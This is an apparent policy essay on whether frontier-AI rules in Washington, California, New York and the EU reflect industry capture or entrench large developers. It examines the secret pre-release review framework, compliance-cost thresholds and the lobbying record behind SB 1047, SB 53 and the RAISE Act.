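The one known omission from the final version is a process for companies to publicly report incidents in which unreleased models cause harm outside the lab. This would be important evidence of corrosive capture if an earlier draft had included such a process and a company had crossed it out, but it would mean much less if no official had ever proposed one. News reports don't establish which happened.

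Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that smaller developers feared customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". The framework excludes open-weight models, so their developers escape the review but can't earn its implied endorsement. Nolan also notes that the exemption could help companies that are trying to catch up. Only evidence of what customers do would show which effect is larger.

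On 9 September the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led a letter asking Trump to release the framework, including its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations signed, from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity.

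The government has since refused to release the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against abuses of executive power, requested the documents in August and sued on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold every page. The framework takes up seven of those pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of the records and found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

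Twenty-eight of the withheld records on the list are messages telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. The government says it must keep them secret because the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to it. This suggests that early access goes mainly to organisations that already buy from the developer, so a hospital or bank that uses a rival's model may have to wait. The first message is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and more than a month before officials finished the framework, so they were apparently running the system while still writing its rules.

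Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the outcome of a review or disclose that one took place, CBS News reported. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman said so. He called the process "productive".

The claim that developers see more than the public is well supported. But the White House chose the secrecy, which doesn't show whether the rules are strict or weak, because a government can hide either just as easily.

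### How far officials depend on goodwill

Every part of the framework that officials have described requires a developer's consent. The White House took the same approach on 29 September, when Trump and six companies signed a one-page accord. The companies promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump said they would be "policing each other". Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, found the accord very close to the voluntary pledge President Biden obtained in 2023, except for a new commitment to embed outside experts.

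Officials can also make it hard for companies to refuse requests. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the June export controls turned later requests into implied orders. The administration shut down Anthropic's best model for 18 days, so it could presumably have insisted on a 90-day review or an incident-reporting duty if it had wanted one. Its deference to industry on those points looks more like a preference, which the president has stated openly, than a result of needing access for tests.

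Goodwill probably matters more to CAISI's evaluators, who have no comparable powers, than to the White House officials above them.

### Collin Burns and the revolving door

In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, as CAISI's director after four days. According to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk, the White House had him removed after realising that he used to work for Anthropic. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) gives a milder account from the Commerce Department, which said Burns was still going through the hiring process when it chose someone else.

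A strict rule against recent industry employees could justify Burns' removal, but there is no sign of one. The administration took advice on AI policy from Sacks, a venture capitalist, and it was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. The removal is therefore better evidence of its quarrel with Anthropic than of how it handles conflicts of interest.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Axios reported on 20 July that Fall was resigning after three months, less than two weeks before the framework was due. The director of NIST was to take over temporarily. An office that keeps losing its director is in a weak position to argue with the NSA or a developer, whatever the next director's background.

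Research on other agencies suggests that movement between government and industry can make regulators lenient, though it doesn't show that it always does. Some of the clearest evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and the resulting patents were of lower quality, measured by citations from later patents.

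Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, mostly behaved differently. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues followed 336 of them through 284 civil cases in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). Their main results fit the idea that lawyers who want a private-sector job enforce the law more aggressively, because winning hard cases shows employers their skill. Results for some groups of lawyers pointed towards leniency.

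The difference probably depends on what a future employer wants. A patent applicant benefits from a generous examiner, while a law firm wants someone who can win cases. AI evaluators could face both incentives. Developers pay well for people who can break a model's safeguards, so a tester has good reason to find as many flaws as possible. But a tester who hopes for a job with a developer might be more careful not to offend it when deciding whether to publish the flaws or how serious to call them.

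Burns had moved in the other direction, from industry to government, which researchers have studied less. Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser's *The Value of the Revolving Door* (2014) looked at people who left companies for senior Defense Department posts. Their former companies' share prices rose more than expected when the appointments were announced. Investors evidently expected the companies to benefit, but the price rises don't show whether they did. The Defense Department also buys from those companies, whereas CAISI mostly tests and advises.

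These findings don't justify barring everyone who has worked for a developer from agency jobs. Few other people have trained or tested a frontier model, so without these hires an agency would depend even more on the developers' explanations. Requiring officials to sell their shares in developers and stay out of decisions about a recent employer would address the conflict of interest more directly.

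### Do tests of Chinese models help American companies?

The British government wrote Inspect and made its code public, and Carnegie Mellon wrote ExploitBench. These examples count against the idea that developers control shared testing. They are less reassuring in the United States, where the benchmark used to decide whether a model is covered is classified.

The assessment of Kimi K3 is also hard to explain as a favour that developers got in return for access. Moonshot isn't a partner of either institute, and the work had an obvious security purpose. The testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once given a way in. They published these findings on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and before anyone could download its weights.

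The report was still commercially useful to American developers. Kimi K3 threatened their sales because it was cheap and nearly as good, and two governments had now reported that it was far behind in hacking and poorly safeguarded. The comparison was a fair measure of maximum ability, since the testers switched off the American models' safeguards too. But a customer who read only the headline might conclude that Kimi K3 was worse overall, which the tests did not examine.

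The testers' other work makes deliberate favouritism less likely. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had called another Chinese model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It rated GLM-5.2's overall ability level with that of an OpenAI model only six months older, which gives customers little reason to pay American prices. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do. A department intent on helping American companies would have published the results while those companies' investors were worried about DeepSeek.

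The government's choice of what to publish is a bigger problem than how it runs the tests. In June the White House told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, but both July reports still came out, so the pause evidently allowed reports on Chinese models. Americans could read their government's findings about two Chinese models while its findings about American models stayed private. This benefits American developers even if they didn't ask for it and every published number is right. AISI's publications don't have this imbalance, because it has also published unfavourable results about OpenAI's models.

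### The case against the proof standard

Carpenter and Moss's three-step standard requires a definite public interest, a shift in policy away from it, and proof that industry intended the shift and plausibly caused part of it. The cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 fits the third step well. Companies asked for a shorter review, people with access to the president argued for one, and the text changed in their direction within two weeks. Trump's dislike of regulation and the divisions among his advisers could explain some of the change, but the standard only requires industry to have caused a real part of it.

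It is hard to show that 90 days was better for the public than 30. AISI and CAISI took a week for a preliminary look at Kimi K3, but repairing weak safeguards takes longer, and AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 lasted from May to August. Thirty days may be enough to find out what a model can do but not to fix the problems testers find. Without an official estimate of the time needed, nobody can say whether the cut harmed the public or removed two months of unnecessary waiting. If the cut was regulatory capture, it happened through phone calls and meetings, and could have happened even if no company had ever shared a test with the government.

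For the framework, outsiders can't even complete the second step, because they have neither the draft nor the final text. The most useful records would be:

- every draft of the order, with the date on which 90 days became 30;
- the draft framework, the companies' marked-up copies and the final version;
- any official estimate of how long a proper test takes;
- the NSA's reasons for its threshold, and whatever developers told the agency about it;
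- test results, with the changes officials requested and the developers' replies.

The government's list of withheld records includes a draft order dated 24 May, three days after Trump cancelled the signing and nine days before he signed. The draft could show whether officials had already shortened the review before the final negotiations. But in September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the trusted partners' identities, the terms for joining a related cybersecurity clearinghouse, and the legal authority for both programmes. The narrowed request does not cover the companies' edits, so the group could win its case and still not learn what they changed. Congressional committees could demand the edits directly from the companies, which would avoid at least some of the arguments about presidential privilege.

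## Do rules for the largest developers keep smaller ones out?

A rule can protect large developers from competition even if none of them asked for it. Much of the cost of complying is about the same for firms of any size. A start-up needs roughly as many hours as Google to write a safety report on a model, but Google can spread the cost over far more customers.

Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. The burden then depends on a firm's revenue, and on whether the law exempts firms below some threshold, here $500 million:

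| Yearly revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |
| Just over $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| Just under $500 million | 1% | 0 |
| $10 million | 50% | 0 |

The smallest firm probably closes without the exemption. The exemption gives small firms a slight advantage over the largest firms, but it leaves the firm just over the threshold worst off, because that firm pays 40 times the largest firm's share while competing with firms that pay nothing.

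A firm just below the threshold has a reason to stay there. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, growing from $499 million to $501 million earns it $400,000 but adds $5 million in compliance costs. The extra profit doesn't cover those costs until revenue reaches about $525 million. Firms in a slow-growing industry might stay below the threshold for years, but an AI company that doubles its revenue every year would get from $500 million to $525 million in under four weeks. This incentive is therefore probably too weak to hold back a successful developer.

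The cost of compliance matters even less to someone deciding whether to enter the market, because it deters only those who expected a profit smaller than that cost. Compliance costs $25 million over five years, and few investors can forecast the return on a billion-dollar training run to within $25 million.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, once the cost reached $1 billion, it would rise by another $5 million in about two days.

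### Four thresholds compared

Outside Europe, laws and proposals use both computing power and company size to determine which developers they cover. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| | Training operations | Company size | Duties below the size threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
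| EU AI Act | Over 10^25, or comparable capability | None | No size threshold |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | None |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in total revenue | Basic model report, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in total revenue | Basic model report, incident reports |

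In both states, a developer below the revenue threshold whose model was trained with more than 10^26 operations has to publish only simple facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, but it must also report serious incidents and not mislead people about catastrophic risk. Larger developers must publish and follow a full safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* provides for civil penalties when a large developer breaks these rules, but its penalty clause doesn't mention smaller ones.

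The two states count the revenue of affiliates, so a large company can't avoid the rules by putting its AI work in a subsidiary. They also count revenue unrelated to AI. Amazon and Alibaba pass the revenue test on shopping alone, so whether they are covered depends only on the computing power used for their models.

Anthropic (2026) would count only AI revenue, but its spending test would cover a start-up that has raised billions of dollars and sold nothing. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED's reporter thought a handful of promising start-ups soon could. An earlier Anthropic proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested a revenue cut-off of around $100 million. Anthropic has since raised that figure fivefold, which a developer trying to burden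 its smaller challengers would be unlikely to do.

### Who is covered

Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, so outsiders usually have to infer which developers the rules cover. All four sets of rules almost certainly cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and very probably Meta and SpaceXAI. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of the models the chapter was meant for.

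Open-weight developers differ more in which thresholds their models cross. A model's training operations are roughly six times the number of parameters it uses for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, used 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion fragments, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, above the European threshold and below the American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each fragment, and its total of about 3 × 10^24 is below all four thresholds. Kimi K3, its far more capable successor, may well have passed 10^25.

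None of the four exempts the most capable open models. As the European technology think tank interface explains, the AI Act relieves open-source developers of some documentation duties, but not if their model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for its strictest class. The French developer Mistral would therefore face the strictest European duties for any model above 10^25, even if its revenue were a tiny fraction of Google's. Europe's rule is the most likely to burden a small frontier developer, and several of the developers it could burden are European or release open weights.

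### What compliance costs

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for large models comes from the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules. The estimate covers the toughest version of the AI Act then under negotiation. It assumes that each model would need five extra staff for at least three months, plus outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system.

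| Training operations | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The investment rises 33-fold, but the cost of compliance less than doubles. This supports both the critics' claim that the burden is heavier for smaller developers and the advocates' claim that it is small for all of them. The estimate relies on assumptions and interviews because nobody had yet complied with the law. It also leaves out security, and protecting a model from a foreign intelligence service could easily cost more than all the paperwork.

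Will Rinehart, a critic of regulation, reached a similar order of magnitude in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025). He asked several language models to estimate the hours of work needed to comply with an earlier version of the RAISE Act. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. Even at $400 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost about $1.1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The estimates aren't based on records of actual compliance, and Rinehart himself treats the wide range as a sign of how uncertain the cost is.

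Official figures aren't much more reliable. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department estimated that this would take at most 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that industry groups told the department this estimate was far too low. It also cites a 2018 federal audit of agencies' paperwork estimates, which found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

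New York also requires large frontier developers to share the cost of the office that oversees them. California's justice department expected to spend about $2 million a year on eight staff to enforce SB 53, according to the California Legislature. If New York's office cost the same and five companies split the cost equally, each would pay about $400,000 a year.

So $5 million a year is probably more than enough to comply with a reporting law, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford that. The estimates are a much weaker guide to the cost of a law that lets officials block a release, because a delay could cost a developer far more than the paperwork.

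### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

Economists have much better data on the effects of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, than on those of any AI law. The GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including very small ones.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how the law affected the companies that supply websites with tools such as advertising and visitor statistics. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), they tracked which suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the law took effect. One week later, the websites' use of suppliers had fallen by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop the smaller suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated.

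The usual measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. For four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it comes to 3,000. A 17% rise would take it to about 3,510, roughly the level if the shares became 48%, 30%, 17% and 5%. Most of the rise that Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found was among suppliers that use personal data, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall rise had faded by the end of 2018, but the rise lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

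In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues studied smaller businesses using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimated that the law would reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy. Because the store is a worldwide market, it is hard to find apps unaffected by the law for comparison, and other changes to the store could explain part of the fall.

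These large effects are a reason to worry about applying an AI law to every company that trains a model, but they are poor evidence about a law with a high threshold. One person can write an app in a few weekends, and a few thousand dollars of legal work may be enough to make them give it up. A frontier developer has already raised hundreds of millions of dollars for chips. The GDPR also applied to many small firms that could be driven out, whereas the cost of training keeps most potential competitors out of frontier AI with or without a law.

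The study of websites has a more useful lesson for AI. Websites dropped small suppliers even though nobody had banned them, perhaps because a website could get into trouble for what its suppliers did with personal data, and a well-known supplier looked safer. A bank choosing an AI model might reason the same way, even if the law puts no duty on the bank.

### Cheaper computing brings in more firms

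In December 2023, The Future Society counted only two private developers with training runs above 10^25 operations, one of them unconfirmed, and none above 10^26. But a run of any fixed size gets cheaper over time, even as the largest runs get more expensive. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, a run that costs $100 million today would cost $34 million in three years. A fixed threshold that once covered only the largest developers would then cover much smaller firms.

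In California and New York, the revenue test would exempt these firms from most of the duties. The AI Act has no such test, so a small European company could face the full set of duties as soon as it trained a model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

Laws and bills differ in who can update the thresholds. A Californian department must review the definitions every year from 2027 but can only recommend changes to the legislature, while New York lets its regulators write rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in July 2026, would let an official increase the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

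Raising a threshold spares small firms, but it can also let dangerous models through. As training methods improve, a given capability needs less computing power each year. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense. Californian legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. If that happens, safety and competition will conflict much more directly than they do now. It would be hard to defend exempting a start-up because it has only 30 employees if its model could help someone make a pathogen.

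### Costs that reach customers

Most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models instead of training frontier models themselves, and the RAISE Act doesn't treat them as frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. A start-up that adapts a large open-weight model doesn't fall under either state's law unless the start-up itself uses enough computing power. The first version of New York's law also covered models costing over $5 million that a developer had trained on a larger model's outputs, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*.

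A developer can still use contracts to pass some of its burden on to customers. To convince a regulator that it prevents misuse, it might require customers to check their users' identities, keep records for years or pay for any harm they cause. A large customer can negotiate these terms, while a start-up usually has to accept them or find another model.

Rules on how people use AI can cost small firms more than rules on models do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that such rules can be at least as onerous, and cites the EU's AI Act and several state bills. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) cites published estimates that assessing one AI system under the Act costs €7,500, and that assessment can take up to 17% of a project's total cost. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a figure of up to €400,000 for some types of system. For a start-up with €2 million in revenue, €7,500 is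 under 0.4% of revenue and €400,000 is 20%.

These figures describe individual AI systems, many built by firms that would never come near 10^25 operations, though people sometimes quote them against frontier laws. Someone mainly worried about small businesses should prefer rules that put the duties on a few model developers.

### Evaluators, early access and other advantages of being first

Anthropic's framework would require each covered developer to hire an independent evaluator, and would let an agency stop further releases if the evaluation was missing or inadequate. Anthropic concedes that a mature market of evaluators doesn't exist yet. If established developers have already booked the few qualified evaluators, a newcomer could be unable to get its finished model evaluated, which could keep it out far more effectively than a $5 million bill.

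The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, excuses a developer from outside evaluation if it can't find a qualified evaluator or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that developers typically have the information needed for this comparison only for their own models. An established developer can therefore skip a step that a newcomer has to complete. The Future Society put the cost of outside evaluation at €100,000 to €410,000 a model, so skipping it doesn't save much money, but it could save weeks.

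The White House's voluntary framework also gives its trusted partners an advantage, because a security firm among them could build and sell a product before its rivals had seen the model.

Partners' early access to new models mostly affects competition among customers, but it could also protect established developers. The partners come from the developers' customer lists, so a new developer with few customers has fewer early places to offer. A bank that switched to the new developer might also lose early access to its old supplier's next model. A few weeks' lead may not be enough to keep a customer from leaving a developer whose model is worse or more expensive, and nobody has published evidence that it is. The advantage comes from the government's procedure, so officials could reduce it by publishing the criteria for choosing partners and reserving some places for firms that aren't yet customers.

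### What data would show entrenchment

A rise in the leading developers' market share would not by itself show that a law had kept smaller ones out, because their share could also rise if training became more expensive or their models improved. The GDPR studies could draw on thousands of websites and millions of apps, but frontier AI has perhaps a dozen serious developers, so one company's bad year would change any average.

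Models that fall between the European and Californian thresholds allow a better comparison. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations belongs in its strictest class, while SB 53 doesn't cover it. If the European rule deters smaller developers, they should be more likely than large ones to release such models in the United States but not in Europe, or to stop training just short of 10^25 operations. Europe's privacy and copyright laws could also keep a model out, so researchers would need to know why developers withheld it.

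Regulators could collect most of the other evidence themselves:

- what each developer spends on compliance, with legal work, testing and security counted separately;
- how long each evaluation takes, including the wait for an evaluator, and whether newcomers wait longer;
- how many firms plan a training run above a threshold and then abandon it, and why;
- which customers get early access, and whether they switch developers less often than similar customers without it;
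- whether banks, hospitals and government departments refuse to buy models that no government has reviewed.

They would need to start before a law takes effect to provide a baseline for comparison. For the RAISE Act, that means before 1 January 2027.

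## What company influence did to frontier AI laws

The news reports that Birhane and colleagues analysed could show that companies tried to influence AI rules, but not that the rules changed as a result. Drafts of actual laws are better evidence because anyone can compare an early draft with the final text and check whether the changes match what companies asked for. A change might raise barriers to entry, weaken a duty, fix a real fault in the bill, or do more than one of these.

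### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An early version also required developers to determine that a model was safe before they began training it. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, opposed that requirement in a joint letter with other industry groups. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance and reviewed developers' certifications.

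Most companies wanted to stop the bill. Google predicted that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), and more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter against it. Hardly any start-up spent enough on training for the bill to cover it, but many relied on free open models and feared that large developers would stop releasing them. Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Meta, which released such models, objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", and Meta was right that there were no agreed standards.

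Anthropic negotiated over the bill. In a letter of 23 July, it refused to support the bill as written but promised to do so if legislators made all of its proposed changes (Anthropic, 2024). It wanted developers to publish a safety plan and be honest about following it, without the state dictating the plan's contents. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the developer was liable.

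Wiener amended the bill in August. Most of the requests can be checked against a second letter, in which Anthropic (2024) assessed the new text for Governor Gavin Newsom.

| Anthropic's request | Result in August 2024 | Effect if granted |
|---|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Granted, but another agency took over some of its powers | Weaker oversight |
| Limit the state's power to act before any harm occurs | Largely granted, though the attorney general could still seek court orders | Weaker duties |
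| Make the quality of the safety plan count towards liability | Granted | Stronger incentive to write a good plan |
| Remove the perjury penalty | Granted | Weaker penalty |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, up from 72 hours | Refused | Weaker duty |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused | Lighter duties for cloud companies |

None of these requests would have put a new burden on smaller rivals. Anthropic also asked that the law allow the threshold for covered models to be raised, and that it cover companies adapting someone else's model only above a high cut-off. Its only request that obviously related to competition was to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing and AI models. That section might have protected small customers.

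Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). This is the clearest evidence of company influence in any of these laws, because legislators seldom link an amendment to one company so openly. Russell Wald of Stanford University complained that the changes appeased "a couple of leading AI companies" and did little for academics or open-source developers.

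Anthropic had a reasonable argument for its main request. Its own safety policy was less than a year old, and the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. State officials with no experience of building frontier models could easily have written worse rules and made them compulsory. But liability mostly takes effect after a disaster has happened.

On 21 August Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. The same day OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill, arguing that Washington should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision. OpenAI objected to California acting at all, so no amendment could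 have resolved its objection. Elon Musk, who ran the rival developer xAI, endorsed the bill.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used for anything risky. He also asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach.

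A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models and puts its main duties on an even smaller group of companies. He accepted a size threshold this time, so the lighter duties probably made the difference. Industry had already fought SB 1047 hard, with 165 companies and organisations registering opposition, according to San Francisco Public Press. But Newsom had also asked for rules based on evidence, and SB 53 would help to produce that evidence by making developers report incidents. Eight Californian Democrats in Congress had also urged him to veto SB 1047. Nobody outside his office can say how much each of these influenced him.

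### What SB 53 kept and dropped

SB 53 kept the published safety plan, whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster. Wiener left out the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, the shutdown requirement and the state board. Legislators then narrowed the new bill in August and September 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists most of the changes in its analysis and says they were meant "to address opposition concerns".

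| Earlier text in 2025 | Final text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits | Weaker duty |
| Fines of up to $10 million | Fines of up to $1 million | Weaker penalty |
| Report theft of a model's parameters if it could create a safety risk | Report it only if someone dies or is injured | Weaker duty |
| Attorney general can update which developers the law covers | A state department can only advise the legislature | Weaker oversight |
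| Whistleblower protection includes contractors | Contractors excluded | Weaker protection |
| Public information on risks from internal use | Confidential summaries to the state | Less public scrutiny, better security |
| Main duties start at $100 million in revenue | Main duties start at $500 million | Fewer firms covered, lower barrier to entry |
| A catastrophe harms more than 100 people | A catastrophe harms more than 50 people | Wider coverage |

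The change on theft is the hardest to defend, because officials would want to know about a stolen model before anyone gets hurt. Removing audits also went against the advice of the governor's own experts, who had recommended independent evaluation. But there was a sound argument for keeping some details of internal testing out of public reports, because they could help an attacker.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most incidents and doesn't protect contractors. Anthropic had asked for both in 2024 without success. But the law lacks the liability clause that Anthropic had called the core of its proposal, so the company supported a law weaker than its own plan in an important respect. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic announced its support only days before the bill passed.

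Companies took part in the negotiations, but the record doesn't connect each edit to a particular company. San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff who was involved in individual changes, and a spokesperson said they were unable to answer. His communications director said the talks had included the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener negotiated with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. The committee's analysis is therefore good evidence that opponents as a group got the bill weakened, but much poorer evidence that any particular opponent did.

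The same analysis contains the best evidence of an attempt to raise barriers to entry. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and another trade group complained that the bill exempted small developers whose models might be just as dangerous, and wanted it to cover every frontier model regardless of its developer's size. The governor's experts had also warned against thresholds based on company size, so the complaint wasn't merely a pretext. But the change would have put the main duties on smaller competitors, and legislators rejected it. The trade groups may also have asked for a wider bill in the hope that more companies would fight it.

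In a letter to Newsom that August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI instead proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. It also wanted smaller developers exempted. Recognizing these agreements would have avoided duplicate paperwork, but it would also have let a developer satisfy state law through a CAISI agreement, which is voluntary and largely secret. The final law has a similar provision but removes most of the advantage to OpenAI, because it only lets a state office accept federal rules or guidance that are at least as strict as the state's own.

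### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The New York bill barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing almost the whole text. The new wording was nearly identical to SB 53, according to sources who had seen her version, cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators resisted and won back some of what she had cut, according to City & State New York (2025). She signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that they pass the agreed changes, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

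The final law does not ban dangerous releases, and it caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it also uses California's revenue threshold to define large developers, while the original used their computing. This removed the main duties from some smaller developers. But New York is still stricter than California in requiring incident reports within 72 hours and having a new office to oversee developers.

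In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry on one side and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules on the other. New York also had a good reason to copy California, because one set of definitions and reports is cheaper to follow than two. That reason doesn't apply to the fines. Different penalties in two states don't add any compliance work, so the tenfold cut looks like a concession.

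Companies may have needed to win some of these arguments only once. Once they had helped weaken SB 53, Hochul could propose its wording in New York as an established standard, whether or not a lobbyist suggested it.

Anthropic also supported SB 315, Illinois's transparency law, but an endorsement doesn't reveal whether the company changed the text.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

In Europe, some of the most effective lobbying came from small developers. OpenAI had told officials in 2022 that its general-purpose models were not inherently high-risk. In June 2023, the European Parliament decided not to classify such models as high-risk by default, but it proposed duties for every foundation model. That November, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct with no penalties at first. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which were trying to catch up with American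 developers, had lobbied their governments for lighter rules.

The final AI Act places its heaviest binding duties on the most powerful models and gives the others mainly documentation and copyright duties. This split answered a fair complaint from small developers and also weakened Parliament's text. It is poor evidence that established companies used regulation to keep out competitors, since the companies that lobbied hardest were the ones such a barrier would have kept out.

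The Act left most of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about 1,000 participants. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had been given privileged access, including their own workshops with the experts in charge. Most civil-society groups could take part only through large meetings and written comments.

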